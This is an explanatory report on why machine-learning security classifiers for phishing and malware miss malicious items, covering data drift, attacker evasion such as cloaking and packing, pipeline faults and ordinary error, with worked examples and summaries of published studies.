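# Diagnosing missed detections by machine-learning security classifiers: data drift, evasion and internal model failure

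## What is a missed detection, and what can cause one?

Organisations receive far more emails, files and login attempts than people can inspect, so security teams use software to sort them first. Much of that software consists of machine-learning classifiers, which learn from past items labelled "malicious" or "harmless" and then sort new items into the same two classes. When an item looks malicious enough, the classifier flags it, and the system blocks it or sends it to an analyst. A missed detection, or false negative, is a malicious item that the classifier did not flag.

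A classifier can miss an item because the data has changed since training, because an attacker shaped the item to pass, or because the classifier or the software that feeds it has a fault. The miss can also be an error of the kind every classifier occasionally makes. These causes need different remedies. Retraining on recent data would not fix a broken file parser, for example, nor would repairing the parser stop an attacker who has found out what the classifier ignores.

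### From email to action

When someone in an accounts department receives an email with a fake invoice, the raw item, r, consists of the email's headers, text, links and any attachments. A model computes with numbers, so a piece of code called the feature extractor, φ, first converts the email into a list of numbers, the features x = φ(r). One feature might be the number of links, and another the age in days of the website behind a link. Text is harder to convert, but *Machine Learning (In) Security* (2020) describes a simple method, which is to count how often each word of a fixed vocabulary occurs. The vocabulary comes from the training data, so a word that was absent from those data is not represented in x.

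The model f then turns the features into a score f(x), say between 0 and 1, where a higher score means a more suspicious email. The team sets a threshold t, and the classifier flags every item that scores above it. If t is 0.80 and the fake invoice scores 0.77, the email passes. In symbols, a missed detection is a malicious item r for which

f(φ(r)) ≤ t.

A problem with any symbol in that line can cause a missed detection. An attacker can change r, a software update can accidentally change φ, f may have been trained on mail that no longer resembles today's, and somebody may have set t too high.

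A missed detection and a successful attack are different events, although they often coincide. *From reactive to proactive* (2026), a blog post by Cloudflare, which sells email filtering, describes a filter that combines a model's risk score with sender reputation, link behaviour and historical context before it blocks, quarantines or allows a message. An email that the classifier misses may therefore still be quarantined, and one that it flags may still reach the inbox if a later step fails.

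Two rates describe how well a classifier does. Recall is the share of malicious items that it flags, and the false-positive rate is the share of harmless items that it flags:

recall = P( f(φ(r)) > t | r is malicious )

false-positive rate = P( f(φ(r)) > t | r is harmless )

Missed detections and false alarms both depend on the threshold t. With a lower threshold, the classifier catches more attacks but also raises more false alarms, which is why teams don't keep lowering it until no attacks are missed.

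### An invented mail service

Some round numbers help. An invented mail service handles 1,000,000 messages a day, of which 1,000 are phishing, that is, messages that try to trick the recipient into giving up a password, paying money or opening a harmful file. Its classifier has a recall of 95% and a false-positive rate of 0.1%. On an average day that gives:

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
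| Phishing | 950 | 50 | 1,000 |
| Harmless | 999 | 998,001 | 999,000 |
| Total | 1,949 | 998,051 | 1,000,000 |

The service raises 1,949 alerts. Slightly more than half are false because harmless mail is far more common than phishing, even though the classifier wrongly flags only one harmless message in a thousand. Doubling that false-positive rate to 0.2% would add another 999 false alerts a day.

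The 50 misses lie among 998,051 messages that nobody has any particular reason to open.

### Four causes, and how they overlap

- Drift, or distribution shift, is a change in the data, or in how the data relate to the malicious label, since training. A new invoicing service becomes popular, say, and phishing emails that imitate it look like nothing in the training data.
- Evasion is the deliberate shaping of a malicious item, or of its delivery, so that the classifier passes it. A sender might put the link inside a picture because the feature extractor reads links only from text.
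- An internal fault is a defect in the feature extractor, the data feeds, the weights (the numbers that the model learned), the threshold or the training that makes the system err.
- Ordinary error is a miss that a healthy classifier makes at its known error rate on familiar data. At 95% recall, one phishing message in twenty gets through with nothing broken and nothing new.

An internal fault can be as simple as a parsing error. *AI Total* (Sopan and Berlin, 2021) describes a dashboard that the security company Sophos uses to monitor its malware classifiers. A data scientist using it noticed that a model for detecting malicious PDFs performed poorly on one family of malware. The samples were PDFs compressed in Gzip archives, and the model was analysing each archive as if it were the PDF. The team fixed the parsing, which was the right repair whether or not the senders meant to evade detection.

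Other classifications divide failures by intent. *Failure Modes in Machine Learning* (Siva Kumar, O'Brien et al., 2019), from Microsoft and Harvard, separates intentional failures, in which an adversary subverts the system, from unintended ones. Its six unintended failures include distributional shift and incomplete testing, but no plain software bug like the one at Sophos. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea et al., 2025), the taxonomy of the US standards institute NIST, covers only attacks and sorts them partly by stage. Evasion happens at deployment, when the attacker modifies the items the trained model has to judge, and poisoning happens during training, when the attacker tampers with the data or the model itself.

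Intent is an awkward way to classify the causes of a missed detection. Evasion and poisoning are both deliberate, but evasion can succeed against a classifier that works exactly as its makers built it, while poisoning causes an internal fault by leaving a defect in the weights. A backdoor is behaviour planted in a model that makes it err when a secret trigger is present. To use one, the attacker usually needs control over both the training data and the later malicious item.

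Drift and evasion overlap even more. Security researchers tend to use "concept drift" for every kind of shift, as does *ADAPT* (2025), a work on malware detection. It lists harmless changes, such as new functions in ordinary apps, alongside changes in malware, including the obfuscation and packing (compressing or encrypting a program so that its contents are hard to read) that attackers use to try to avoid detection. In this usage, a successful evasion technique becomes drift when it spreads. The narrower definitions above keep a useful distinction, because only evasion requires somebody to have shaped the item in order to pass. But evasion also changes the data, so a measurement that shows only that the data have changed is consistent with either.

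A second case from Sophos involved both drift and an internal fault. The company's model for Microsoft Office files suddenly performed worse. The dashboard showed a surge of incoming files, most of them Excel documents and unlike the usual training data. Many were malformed, and the model had failed to scan them. When the data scientists left the Excel files out of the calculation, performance returned to normal. The case was drift because the mix of files had changed, and also an internal fault because the system could not scan some of the files it received. Sopan and Berlin acknowledge that a fall in measured performance may come from the model, the pipeline, the data or some combination.

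### Several causes for one miss

The definition of a cause should therefore allow for more than one. The philosopher David Lewis, whose account opens the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Counterfactual Theories of Causation* (2001), took a cause to be something that makes a difference, in that without it at least some of its effects would have been absent too. For a missed detection, a cause is anything that would have had to be different for the classifier to catch the item.

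Suppose that the fake invoice, which scored 0.77 against a threshold of 0.80, would have scored 0.90 with an ordinary link and up-to-date data. The attacker hid the link in a picture, which lowered the score by 0.06. The website reputation feed had also stopped updating on Monday, which lowered it by another 0.07. The classifier would have caught the email if either problem had been absent, because it would have scored 0.83 with an ordinary link or 0.84 with a working feed. Evasion and internal fault are therefore both causes of this miss, and a team that stops looking after finding one will miss the other.

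The simple test, which undoes one change at a time, is known to miss some causes. Suppose the picture lowers the email's score by 0.15 and the dead feed lowers it by 0.20, leaving it at 0.55. Undoing the picture alone raises the score to 0.70, and repairing the feed alone raises it to 0.75. Neither is enough to catch the email, so the test finds no cause, even though undoing both restores the score to 0.90. Philosophers call this overdetermination, and Lewis thought that such cases have no clear answer about what caused what. An investigator doesn't need that answer, provided that the tests include combinations of changes.

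Lewis also counted something as a cause if, without it, the effect would have been much less likely but still possible. This version suits drift because a team may be able to show that the classifier now misses a certain kind of phishing email more often than it did, even though nobody can say exactly what a particular email would have looked like if the world had not changed.

Ordinary error is harder to fit into this scheme. A lower threshold or a better model would have caught the item, so in a sense the threshold and the model caused the miss, but there is no specific event to identify and nothing to repair. In practice, a team concludes that a miss was ordinary error after looking for the other causes and not finding them, so the conclusion may be wrong if the search was incomplete.

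### Why misses are hard to see

Somebody has to know about a missed detection before they can diagnose it. An analyst can discover a false alarm by opening the alert and finding a harmless newsletter, but a miss produces no alert to open.

The obvious way to look for misses is to check some unflagged mail by hand. *Dos and Don'ts of Machine Learning in Computer Security* (2020) recommends manual checks of a random sample as one way to verify labels, but warns that reliable labels are typically not available for many security problems, such as detecting malware or network attacks. Because misses are rare, finding them in a random sample takes a lot of reading. In the invented mail service, 10,000 random unflagged messages contain 0.5 misses on average, and about six such samples in ten contain none. Reading one sample at a minute a message would take about 167 hours. If recall fell to 90%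 and the number of misses doubled, the average would rise from 0.5 to 1, but a single day's sample would be too small to distinguish that rise from chance.

So teams depend mostly on victims and on users who report what they find in their inboxes. These labels arrive after the event, if at all. *Phishing in Organizations* (2021) followed a large company for 15 months and sent its staff simulated phishing emails. Employees who used computers frequently at work reported 22% of the simulated emails they received, and other groups reported about 10% or less. Of those who fell for an email and took the dangerous step, such as enabling macros (small programs inside a document), 6% reported it immediately. Between 30% and 40% of all reports came within the first half hour, so underreporting is a bigger problem than delay. If users of the invented service reported 22% of its 50 daily misses, 39 would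 stay unknown.

Most reports are also wrong. According to Cloudflare's customer help page, *Phish submissions*, users who report a missed phishing email are mistaken about 90% of the time. Cloudflare gives no published method for this figure, which appears beside an offer to review such reports for the customer. Independent figures are fairly close. In the company study, staff reported 7,191 emails that were not part of the exercise. Of these, 3,531 were benign and 2,371 were spam or unwanted newsletters, which leaves about 18%. Bono (2025), in *Randomized Controlled Trials for Phishing Triage Agent*, drew 93 emails at random from those that Microsoft employees had reported, and expert graders found 11 of them malicious, about 12%. With a sample that small, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from roughly 7% to 20%.

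This can happen even when people are careful. In *Nebulon Enterprise Simulated Threats for Phishing Research (NEST-Phish)* (2026), participants labelled 25.3% of phishing emails legitimate and 11.2% of legitimate emails phishing. If users of the invented service judged every delivered message with those error rates, they would correctly report about 37 of the 50 misses and wrongly report about 112,000 harmless messages. Real users report far less readily than that, but they too receive far more harmless messages than misses.

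Having professionals review the reports helps less than you might hope. Bono's trial of an AI assistant sold by Microsoft included a control group of 52 security analysts who worked without it. On average, they recognised 79% of the malicious emails, and only 42% of the emails they called malicious were malicious.

For malware, labels often come from other detection products. Sophos, for example, combines its own rules with a weighted vote among vendors. A file's label can change as more becomes known about it, which can change the classifier's measured performance, such as last month's recall, even when the classifier and the files stay the same. *LAMDA* (2025), a multi-year collection of Android malware, tracks these label changes as antivirus engines revise their verdicts.

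Counts of reported misses inherit all these weaknesses. Cloudflare gives such counts for one category, phishing that imitates sales offers: users flagged an average of 965 missed messages a day in the third quarter of 2025 and 769 in the fourth. The company credits a new model for the fall of about 20%. The number of reported misses, however, is a product of three things:

reported misses = attacks × (1 − recall) × share of misses that users report

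If attacks and reporting habits stayed the same, a classifier that started at 95% recall would have reached about 96%. But the count would be the same without any improvement in the classifier if there were a fifth fewer attacks, or if users had become a fifth less likely to report. Cloudflare's explanation may well be right, but the two figures are not enough to establish it.

Without prompt, reliable labels, many teams monitor logged inputs and scores for unusual changes. *Tracing Distribution Shifts with Causal System Maps* (2025) points out that an alert about such a change can come from a pipeline fault, a change in the system's logic or a natural change in how people behave.

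## How does a change in the data cause misses?

A classifier's measured recall applies only to items that resemble those in the test set. After testing, the data keep changing while the model f and the threshold t stay fixed. Not all of these changes affect recall, but some reduce it severely.

### Three kinds of drift

Let y = 1 stand for a malicious item and y = 0 for a harmless one. The joint distribution of features and labels is

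p(x, y) = p(x) · p(y | x)

where p(x) is how often items with features x turn up, and p(y | x) is how likely such items are to be malicious or harmless. *Transcending Transcend* (2020), a work on malware classifiers, and *ADAPT* distinguish three changes:

- Covariate shift: p(x) changes. Apps begin to call some function of the operating system more often, for example.
- Label shift: p(y) changes, where p(y = 1) is the overall share of malicious items. A large campaign triples the amount of phishing, say.
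- Concept shift: p(y | x) changes, so that items with the same features are now more likely, or less likely, to be malicious. Attackers might start to put fake login pages on a file-sharing site that only ordinary customers used before.

Recall is an average over malicious items only, so it depends on p(x | y = 1), the mix of features among them. The classifier in the invented mail service catches 950 of 1,000 phishing messages a day. If phishing triples and its mix stays the same, the classifier performs as well as before, with 95% recall, but misses rise from 50 to 150 a day and the company has three times as many incidents.

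Suppose that 100 of the original 1,000 phishing messages consist mainly of a picture, and that the classifier catches 68% of those and 98% of the rest. Picture messages then become more popular, and both the harmless and the phishing ones quadruple in number. The classifier now misses 146 of 1,300 phishing messages, so its recall drops from 95% to 89%, even though it still catches the same share of each type.

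Concept shift can do more damage. Suppose that 20,000 messages a day link to the file-sharing site and that the classifier passes them all, which is sensible while only two of them are phishing. If 200 of them are phishing, there are 198 extra misses and recall falls to 79%. No threshold helps here, because the new phishing messages have the same features as the harmless ones. (If the attackers picked the site because filters trust it, these misses are evasion as well.)

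Real data rarely change in only one of these ways. Fernando and Komninos (2026) point out in *Evaluating and Combatting the Impact of Concept Drift* that when p(x) and p(y | x) both change, the classifier's error can rise, fall or stay the same. Evidence of drift is therefore not enough to show that drift caused a particular miss.

### New features and familiar ones

*Is It Overkill?*, by Chen, Zhang and colleagues, distinguishes two ways in which new attacks can differ from the training data. Feature-space drift is a change in the set of features itself, from F to F′, as when an attack contains something that did not exist at training time. Data-space drift is a change in the distribution D(F) over a fixed set of features, as when familiar things appear in unfamiliar amounts or take on a new meaning. The paper's example is ransomware, which encrypts a victim's files and demands payment.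 If new ransomware uses a cryptography library that nobody had seen before, "library X is present" is a new feature, so the drift is in feature space. If it writes to disk ten times as often as earlier ransomware, the existing feature "number of writes" already captures the change, so the drift is in data space.

The team tested which kind matters more on about 32,000 malicious and 279,000 harmless Android apps from 2015 to 2021. They trained one classifier on the first three months of data and never updated it. They retrained two others every month on the latest three months, one using the 20,000 features chosen at the start and the other reselecting 20,000 each time. They measured F1, which combines recall with the share of alerts that are correct. The unchanged classifier got steadily worse. The two retrained classifiers did about equally well over the whole period, even though the number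 of distinct features in the data grew from about 100,000 to 3.6 million and only about 2,100 of the original 20,000 still occurred in any app at the end. The result was the same for Windows programs from 2017 and 2018.

So most of the loss came from changes that the old features could express. However, data-space drift includes both features that have merely become more common and features whose meaning has changed, and the experiment does not separate the two.

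The finding also depends on good labels. Updating the features did help when the researchers trained a classifier on its own predictions instead of true labels. *Detecting Concept Drift in Evolving Malware Families Using Rule-Based Classifier Representations* (Kalný, Jureček and Stamp, 2026) cites a contrary result by Ceschin and colleagues, who improved F1 by 22% on one Android collection and 9% on another by updating the feature selection as well as the classifier. An investigator who finds an unknown library in a missed file should treat it as a possible cause that needs checking. A fixed feature extractor ignores the library, so the classifier misses the file only if the features it does extract look harmless enough.

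### A new attack among the harmless items

A classifier gives every item a score, including items unlike anything in its training data. For example, a classifier may have learned to recognise ransomware by the number of files a program writes. If a new criminal group instead steals files and threatens to publish them, its program writes almost no files. On that feature the program resembles a text editor or music player, so the classifier gives it a similar score and misses it. This can happen even if the group did not know that the classifier existed.

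A malware family is a group of related malicious programs. When a detector is trained mostly on the families common at the time, its performance falls as other families replace them. *TESSERACT* (2024), a paper on bias in malware experiments, calls this time decay.

A change in the data can reduce detection of one malware family without affecting others. Kalný and colleagues studied the six largest families in EMBER2024, a public collection of Windows malware. For each family, they trained a small decision tree on each two-month period to tell that family from harmless files, then tested it on the next period. Accuracy settled at around 98% for four of the families but fell to 60% for a family called wacatac in the middle of the year, even though the training data came from the period just before. These figures are not recall, because accuracy also counts harmless files. The trees used only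 10 of 2,568 available features, and a larger model might have lost less accuracy.

The same researchers tested whether changes in the trees' rules from one period to the next correlated with changes in accuracy. Their best measure had an average correlation of 0.419, for classifiers that distinguished between two malware families. For classifiers that distinguished malware from harmless files, one measure had a correlation of 0.8 for wacatac and −0.85 for another family, so the same amount of rule change could accompany better accuracy for one family and worse accuracy for the other.

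### Losses over the years

Fernando and Komninos measured the decline for phishing links. They took about 10,000 web addresses from each of four datasets, dated 2016 to 2024, and described each address by features such as its characters, its domain and its redirections. A random forest, which takes a vote among many decision trees, had the following recall:

| Training data | Tested on 2016 | Tested on 2019 | Tested on 2021 | Tested on 2024 |
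|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 86.3% | 56.2% | 65.9% | 56.9% |
| 2019 | | 83.1% | 75.9% | 68.1% |
| 2021 | | | 78.4% | 68.9% |

The 2016 classifier went from missing about 14 of every hundred phishing links to missing 43 or 44 in the worst years. Its partial recovery on the 2021 links is less impressive because it also flagged 33.4% of the harmless links in that set, compared with 10.8% in the 2016 test.

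Age explains only part of the fall. A classifier trained on 2021 links caught only 78.4% of phishing links from the same dataset, so those links were harder to detect regardless of age. Allowing for this leaves about 12 of the 20 points that the 2016 classifier lost on them. The four datasets also come from different collections, so some of the remaining difference may reflect how people gathered the links.

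The same-year figures may be too high as well. They come from cross-validation, which repeatedly sets aside part of a dataset for testing and trains on the rest. *TESSERACT* warns that this inflates results for malware, because close relatives of the test items end up in the training data. In *CyberCane*, Hakim, Afzal and colleagues (2026) examined a random split of a recent email collection and found that, for 96% of the test emails, the training data contained another version of the same original. Their earlier detector caught 99.7% of phishing emails with another version in the training data and 82.1% of those without one. A team that uses the inflated figure as its baseline will blame drift for misses that the classifier would have made when first deployed.

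### From the laboratory to the customer

Data can also change because a classifier is used in a different environment from the one where its training data was recorded. *ML-Based Behavioral Malware Detection Is Far From a Solved Problem* (Kaya, Chen and colleagues, 2024) studied classifiers that judge a program by what it does when it runs, such as which files it opens and which processes it starts. Developers usually train these classifiers on recordings from a sandbox, an isolated machine on which they can run malware safely, but in use the classifiers have to judge recordings from customers' computers.

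The researchers had about a million recordings of programs running on real Windows computers in over 100 countries. A security company made them in the first half of 2018, after its earlier checks could not determine whether the programs were malicious. The researchers added sandbox recordings of about 110,000 malicious and 40,000 harmless programs from the same period, and tested three existing classifier designs on programs that first appeared after those in the training data. At a false-positive rate of 1%, recall was about 95% when training and testing both used sandbox recordings, but about 17% when a sandbox-trained classifier was tested on recordings from real computers. Training on recordings from real computers raised the 17% to about 49%. All three figures are somewhat too high because the team chose its best models by their test results.

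One reason for the collapse is concept shift. Much malware stops if it detects a sandbox, which leaves a very short recording, so the classifiers learned to treat short recordings as suspicious. On a customer's computer the same malware keeps running, so a short recording is no longer a sign of malware. Another reason is that the behavioural classifier gets a harder mix of programs, because simpler checks deal with the easy cases first. When the sandbox test used a similar mix, recall fell from 95% to about 60%, even though the programs still ran in the sandbox.

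### When harmless mail changes

Drift can cause misses even if the attacks stay the same. If harmless mail comes to look more like phishing, false alarms increase, and the people who handle them may raise the threshold to reduce them. Phishing emails that used to score just above the old threshold would then get through.

Hakim and colleagues measured the first part of this process. They considered an organisation, such as a hospital, that has no labelled harmless mail of its own and sets its threshold on public mail. Their target was a false-positive rate of 1%. They trained classifiers and set thresholds on old collections, then applied them to a 2025 collection of emails written by people and by language models. One classifier used word frequencies, another used embeddings (lists of numbers that represent a text's meaning), and a third compared each email with its nearest neighbours among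 known phishing and harmless emails. With harmless mail from a 2002 collection, the results were:

| Classifier | False-positive rate, old threshold | Recall, old threshold | Recall at a true 1% false-positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word frequencies | 22.9% | 98.2% | 67.8% |
| Embeddings | 20.2% | 99.7% | 65.7% |
| Nearest neighbours | 22.5% | 100.0% | 73.5% |

A hospital that receives 10,000 harmless emails a day would get roughly 2,000 false alarms instead of 100. On three sources of old harmless mail, the classifiers based on word frequencies and embeddings had false-alarm rates 9 to 94 times the 1% target. Recall was very high throughout, so the change had not yet caused many misses.

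The last column shows how many phishing emails per thousand would be missed if the threshold were raised enough to bring false alarms back down. The researchers calculated this with the true labels of the new mail, which a real team would not have. Nobody in the study raised a threshold in response to complaints, but a team that did so with the embedding classifier would go from 3 misses per thousand phishing emails to 343. Security teams do face pressure to deal with alerts. *Measuring Concept Drift in Malware and Network Intrusion Detection Models* (Zhang, 2024) cites interviews in which staff of security operations centres, which monitor an organisation's systems, worried about the volume of unfiltered alerts. In another set of interviews, analysts attributed most "false positives" to legitimate behaviour that had correctly set off an alert.

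Misses of this kind are easy to misdiagnose. The missed emails may look just like the phishing in the training data, and the obvious event in the logs is a change to the threshold. An investigator could reasonably call that an internal fault, but nobody would have changed the threshold if the harmless mail hadn't changed first. The threshold change and the change in harmless mail are both causes in the sense of the previous section.

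Not every change in harmless mail has this effect. Hakim and colleagues kept the phishing the same and changed only which of three older collections the harmless mail came from. The better of the two trained classifiers they compared flagged between 7.6% and 58.4% of harmless mail in four of the six combinations, but less than 1% in the other two. In those two, the threshold had been set on a broad range of mail. Classifiers trained and tested on mail from the same source also flagged about 1% of harmless mail.

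Rewriting the attacks mattered much less. The researchers trained classifiers on phishing written by people and tested them on versions rewritten by language models, with harmless mail from the same source in both cases. The word-frequency classifier caught 91.7% of the rewritten phishing and 89.8% of comparable phishing written by people. The embedding classifier caught 92.6% and 91.6%, respectively. Only a rule that compared an email's words solely with those of known phishing did worse on the rewritten emails, catching 27.2% of them and 44.0% of the others. The rewritten emails were paraphrases of existing ones, so the result is weak evidence about how well classifiers would catch new kinds of fraud invented by language models.

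### Signs of drift and their exceptions

Misses that build up slowly suggest drift, since habits, software and criminal business models tend to change over months. But *Concept Drift Detection and Adaptive Retraining of Malware Classification Models* (2026) notes that drift can also be abrupt or recurring. Phishing about tax returns, for example, would recur. In the study by Kaya and colleagues, the full loss appeared as soon as the classifier was used outside the sandbox. *LAMDA* shows a sharp drop in classifier performance on Android malware between 2016 and 2017. Chen and colleagues saw the F1 of their unchanged Windows classifier fall by 17% after January 2018, but the people who compiled the data had deliberately included malware that was harder to detect in the 2018 portion. A sudden fall may therefore only reflect a change in the source of the data. A slow rise in misses doesn't rule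 out evasion either, because a trick can spread gradually from one group of attackers to another.

Misses from many unrelated senders or malware families also suggest drift. If dozens of them start getting through in the same month, something in their shared surroundings has probably changed, such as a popular invoicing service that they all imitate. The wacatac result does not fit this pattern, because accuracy collapsed on that one family but held steady on four others. Kalný and colleagues treat this as drift, but their figures do not rule out that wacatac's developers altered it to avoid detection.

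Drift often affects harmless items too, whereas an attacker has no reason to alter other people's newsletters. The false alarms in the email study are one example. Kaya and colleagues found another using a tool that sets aside unfamiliar recordings. At a setting that rejected 10% of sandbox recordings, the tool rejected 53% of malicious and 39% of harmless recordings from real computers. Android malware is an exception. According to Kalný and colleagues, Chow and colleagues (2023) traced the decline of an Android classifier to particular malware families and found that harmless apps had very little effect on it. A team that waited for harmless apps to change would have overlooked that drift. A fault in the system can also cause trouble with harmless items without any drift. For example, a reputation feed that stops updating distorts the scores of both harmless and malicious emails.

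## How do attackers cause misses, and what traces do they leave?

An attacker can evade a classifier by keeping malicious content away from it, changing the content without breaking it, or choosing an attack that already resembles ordinary activity. Each method leaves evidence in a different place.

### Content that never reaches the classifier

A classifier can assess only what its scanner retrieves. Suppose a phishing email links to a fake bank page, and the filter opens the link to inspect it. The website detects an automated visitor and returns a harmless page, but a customer who clicks the same link gets a fake login form. Security researchers call this cloaking. A site can also block scanners altogether, for example with an error message or a CAPTCHA, a puzzle meant to keep automated visitors out.

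The victim receives r, and the scanner receives a different item, r′. The low score f(φ(r′)) is correct because r′ is harmless, so the model may be working properly. Retraining could even make it worse. If the team adds the scanner's copy to the training data with the label "malicious", the classifier may learn to flag error pages.

Chiba, Nakano and Koide (2026), in *PhishLumos*, measured how often automated scanners fail to read phishing pages. They took 6,020 web addresses that analysts at Japan's national computer emergency team had confirmed as phishing between January 2023 and March 2025, and grouped them into 103 campaigns of similar sites. Scanners could not retrieve the phishing content for 77.0% of the addresses, or for 85 of the 103 campaigns (82.5%). These failures fell into three groups:

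| What the scanner met | Campaigns | Share of the 85 unreadable | Share of all 103 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cloaking or deceptive redirection | 33 | 38.8% | 32.0% |
| Inaccessible page or blocked scanner | 32 | 37.6% | 31.1% |
| Ambiguous content | 20 | 23.5% | 19.4% |

Chiba and colleagues give only the percentages in the third column and don't say what they are percentages of. The total is probably the 85 unreadable campaigns, since the percentages match counts of 33, 32 and 20 out of 85.

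Only the first row is fairly direct evidence of deception. A "not found" error may come from a site that returns it only to scanners, or from one that the hosting company has already shut down. The figures describe what scanners received when they visited, and the human analysts may have seen the phishing content at another time. The rate of unreadable content rose from 48.7% in 2023 to 95.4% in 2024 and 100% in early 2025. The researchers consider this an escalation by attackers, although faster shutdowns or a change in the scanners could also have contributed.

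Most detectors fail when they cannot read a campaign's content. Phishpedia, which recognises company logos, had a recall of 83.3% on the 18 readable campaigns and 1.2% on the 85 unreadable ones. For ChatPhishDetector, which uses a language model, recall was 100% on the readable campaigns and 34.1% on the unreadable ones.

Malware can also go undetected if it does nothing harmful while it is being scanned. *Moirae* (2026) presents a system that runs Android apps and classifies them by their observed behaviour. Its recall fell to about 77% on apps from 2021, which the paper attributes to some malicious behaviour starting only under conditions that the test run may not create. Attackers don't always set such conditions to fool a scanner. A program that steals banking passwords, for example, has nothing to steal until the user opens a banking app.

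To confirm cloaking, an investigator must compare what the scanner retrieved with a copy of what the victim saw, such as a screenshot or a saved page. If neither copy survives, the site's links to other sites may still help. PhishLumos checks whether an unreadable site shares network addresses, security certificates or registration patterns with other malicious sites. In one case, a suspicious address redirected visitors to a legitimate official website, and a search for the same mismatch found 281 more addresses. The system never treats a page as malicious only because it is unreadable.

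### Content that changes but still works

An attacker can also change the parts of a malicious item that the feature extractor reads, then let the classifier receive it. *Trident* (Saul, Chia and colleagues, 2026) explains that malware developers can obfuscate, encrypt or pack a program, which changes the file's features but not what the program does. The behaviour is much harder to change because the program still has to do its harm. An investigator who has kept the file can therefore examine both the alteration and the malicious function, which is not possible when the scanner received only an error page.

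Much academic research on evasion assumes that the attacker can compute gradients. A gradient shows how much a small change to each feature would raise or lower the classifier's score, which helps the attacker find a small alteration that gets an item past the classifier. Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues (2023), in *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients*, asked whether attackers do this in practice. They searched a public database of AI incidents and found no such case. They then asked a security company for data from its phishing website detector, which uses deep learning to judge how closely a page resembles the real pages of known brands.

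*Do Users fall for Real Adversarial Phishing?* (Draganovic, Dambra and colleagues, 2023) describes a commercial detector that relies on visual similarity. It reports phishing when its confidence is high and treats the page as harmless when its confidence is low. Pages in between go into a queue for analysts, but users can still open them in the meantime. In July 2022 alone, analysts had to check about 9,000 phishing pages that the detector was uncertain about. These pages count as missed detections because the classifier did not flag them and users could open them, but they are also near misses. A phishing page with low confidence never enters the queue, so a study of queued pages leaves out the attacks that fooled the detector most thoroughly.

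Apruzzese and colleagues found that the vast majority of the 9,000 pages were unlike anything in the training data. They attribute most of the detector's failures to "natural" changes that its developers could not have predicted. If they are right, drift, or at least a gap in the training data, caused more of these misses than evasion did.

*Are Adversarial Phishing Webpages a Threat in Reality?* (Yuan, Hao and colleagues, 2024) reprints the results of an analysis in which two researchers tried to infer how attackers had got 100 phishing pages past a detector. The most common tactics were a company name in an altered style (25 pages), a blurry logo (23), cropping (20) and no company name at all (16). The counts for all the tactics add up to 147, so some pages used more than one.

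Attackers have used such tactics for decades, and none of them requires a gradient. Apruzzese and colleagues found no evidence that any attacker had computed one, though they acknowledge that they cannot rule it out. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) makes a similar argument about network traffic classifiers, where an outsider normally has no access to the model's gradients and no intended way to query it.

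These features of a page may not be deliberate tactics. Yuan and colleagues point out that only the attacker could confirm the purpose of a change, and that nobody can check whether the change got the page through without access to the detector. A blurry logo, for example, could also come from enlarging a small copy. Some evidence fits careless work. Draganovic and colleagues judged most of the evasive pages they received to be poorly made, and in user studies with 470 participants, Yuan and colleagues found that people spotted the real evasive pages more easily than ordinary phishing pages. But deliberate evasion could have the same result if the changes that confuse a detector also make a page less convincing.

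### Attacks that resemble harmless activity

Some attacks contain little for a classifier to find. *TraceScope* (2026) reports phishing pages that use generic "security update" templates without a company logo. One page, aimed at Korean speakers, had fields for an email address and password and a warning that the account was restricted, but named no organisation. Detectors that look for logos caught about 0% to 12% of such pages. TraceScope, which interacts with a page and combines several kinds of evidence, caught 56%. Other attackers hosted their scams on Google Forms, which gave them a web address with a good reputation. Attackers who use a stolen login session leave even less to find, because the system treats them as the real user.

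As with the file-sharing site in the previous section, these malicious items have much the same features as harmless ones, so examining those features more closely will not help much. The investigator has to find out what happens around the item, such as where the form sends the password, which other sites load the same code, and what happened to the victim's account afterwards. On the Korean page, TraceScope found disguised code loading from a suspicious storage address and no links to any company's own files. These findings are good evidence of phishing but weaker evidence of evasion, because the attacker may have left out the logo either to get past detectors or to make a single page work on customers of any company. Similarly, an attacker may choose Google Forms simply because it is free and easy to use.

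### Repeated attempts

Investigators can rarely tell from a single item whether someone designed it to evade the classifier. A link inside an image, for example, may be an evasion attempt or an ordinary design choice. Investigators have to infer intent from what the sender tried before, what changed between attempts and how the classifier responded.

One possible trace is a series of nearly identical submissions that ends in success. Suppose a sender's five messages to the invented mail service score 0.96, 0.93, 0.88, 0.84 and 0.79, and only the last falls below the threshold of 0.80 and passes. The steady fall suggests that the sender learned from each rejection, but it could also happen by chance. Five different scores can come in 120 orders, one of which is a steady fall, so if 1,000 senders each sent five messages whose scores varied at random, about eight would show this pattern. If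 only two senders were really probing the classifier, most of the suspicious sequences would be accidental.

A success after many failures is weak evidence that the sender was probing the classifier. At 95% recall, a spammer who varies the wording at random and learns nothing from the results will be blocked about nineteen times for each message that gets through. Harmless senders can produce the same pattern. A marketing department may rewrite a newsletter until it stops landing in the spam folder, and a software company may submit a slightly different version of its program every night. Probing is more likely if the sender keeps the changes that lowered the score, drops those that did not, and sends the successful version in bulk soon afterwards.

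An attacker who probes a detector to evade it may leave a trail of several hundred queries. Apruzzese and colleagues studied a 2021 competition in which teams had to get phishing pages past a detector they could not inspect, using as few queries as possible. The winning team needed 320 queries and the third-placed team 608. Both relied on their knowledge of phishing. The third-placed team submitted its solution first and the winners submitted last, so attackers in a hurry may leave a longer trail.

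Attackers' trial and error may leave no trace in the defender's logs. Saul and colleagues cite research showing that malware developers often submit early versions of their programs to public scanning services and revise them until no scanner flags them. The defender's logs then contain only the finished version. Some systems give attackers little useful feedback. Facebook's spam detector combines several layers, some of them without machine learning, and does not respond immediately, so a sender may not know which message caused which response.

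Another trace is a set of variants that do the same thing but differ in irrelevant content. Their shared behaviour can link them even if the files look different. Saul and colleagues had a language model write detection rules from the recorded behaviour of one month's Windows malware. They combined these rules with the language model's judgement and a conventional classifier that reads only the file. After a year, the combination's F1 was still 0.975, while that of the conventional classifier alone had dropped from 0.975 to 0.91. The researchers explain that new malware often shares behaviour with older malware.

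That helps to group variants, but the differences may have an innocent cause. A newer compiler, the tool that turns source code into a program, changes the file without changing what the program does. Legitimate companies pack their software to save space or deter copying, and newsletters contain a different name and tracking link for each recipient. A change is more suspicious if it does nothing for the program or the reader, lowers the score, and first appears soon after the classifier blocked an earlier version.

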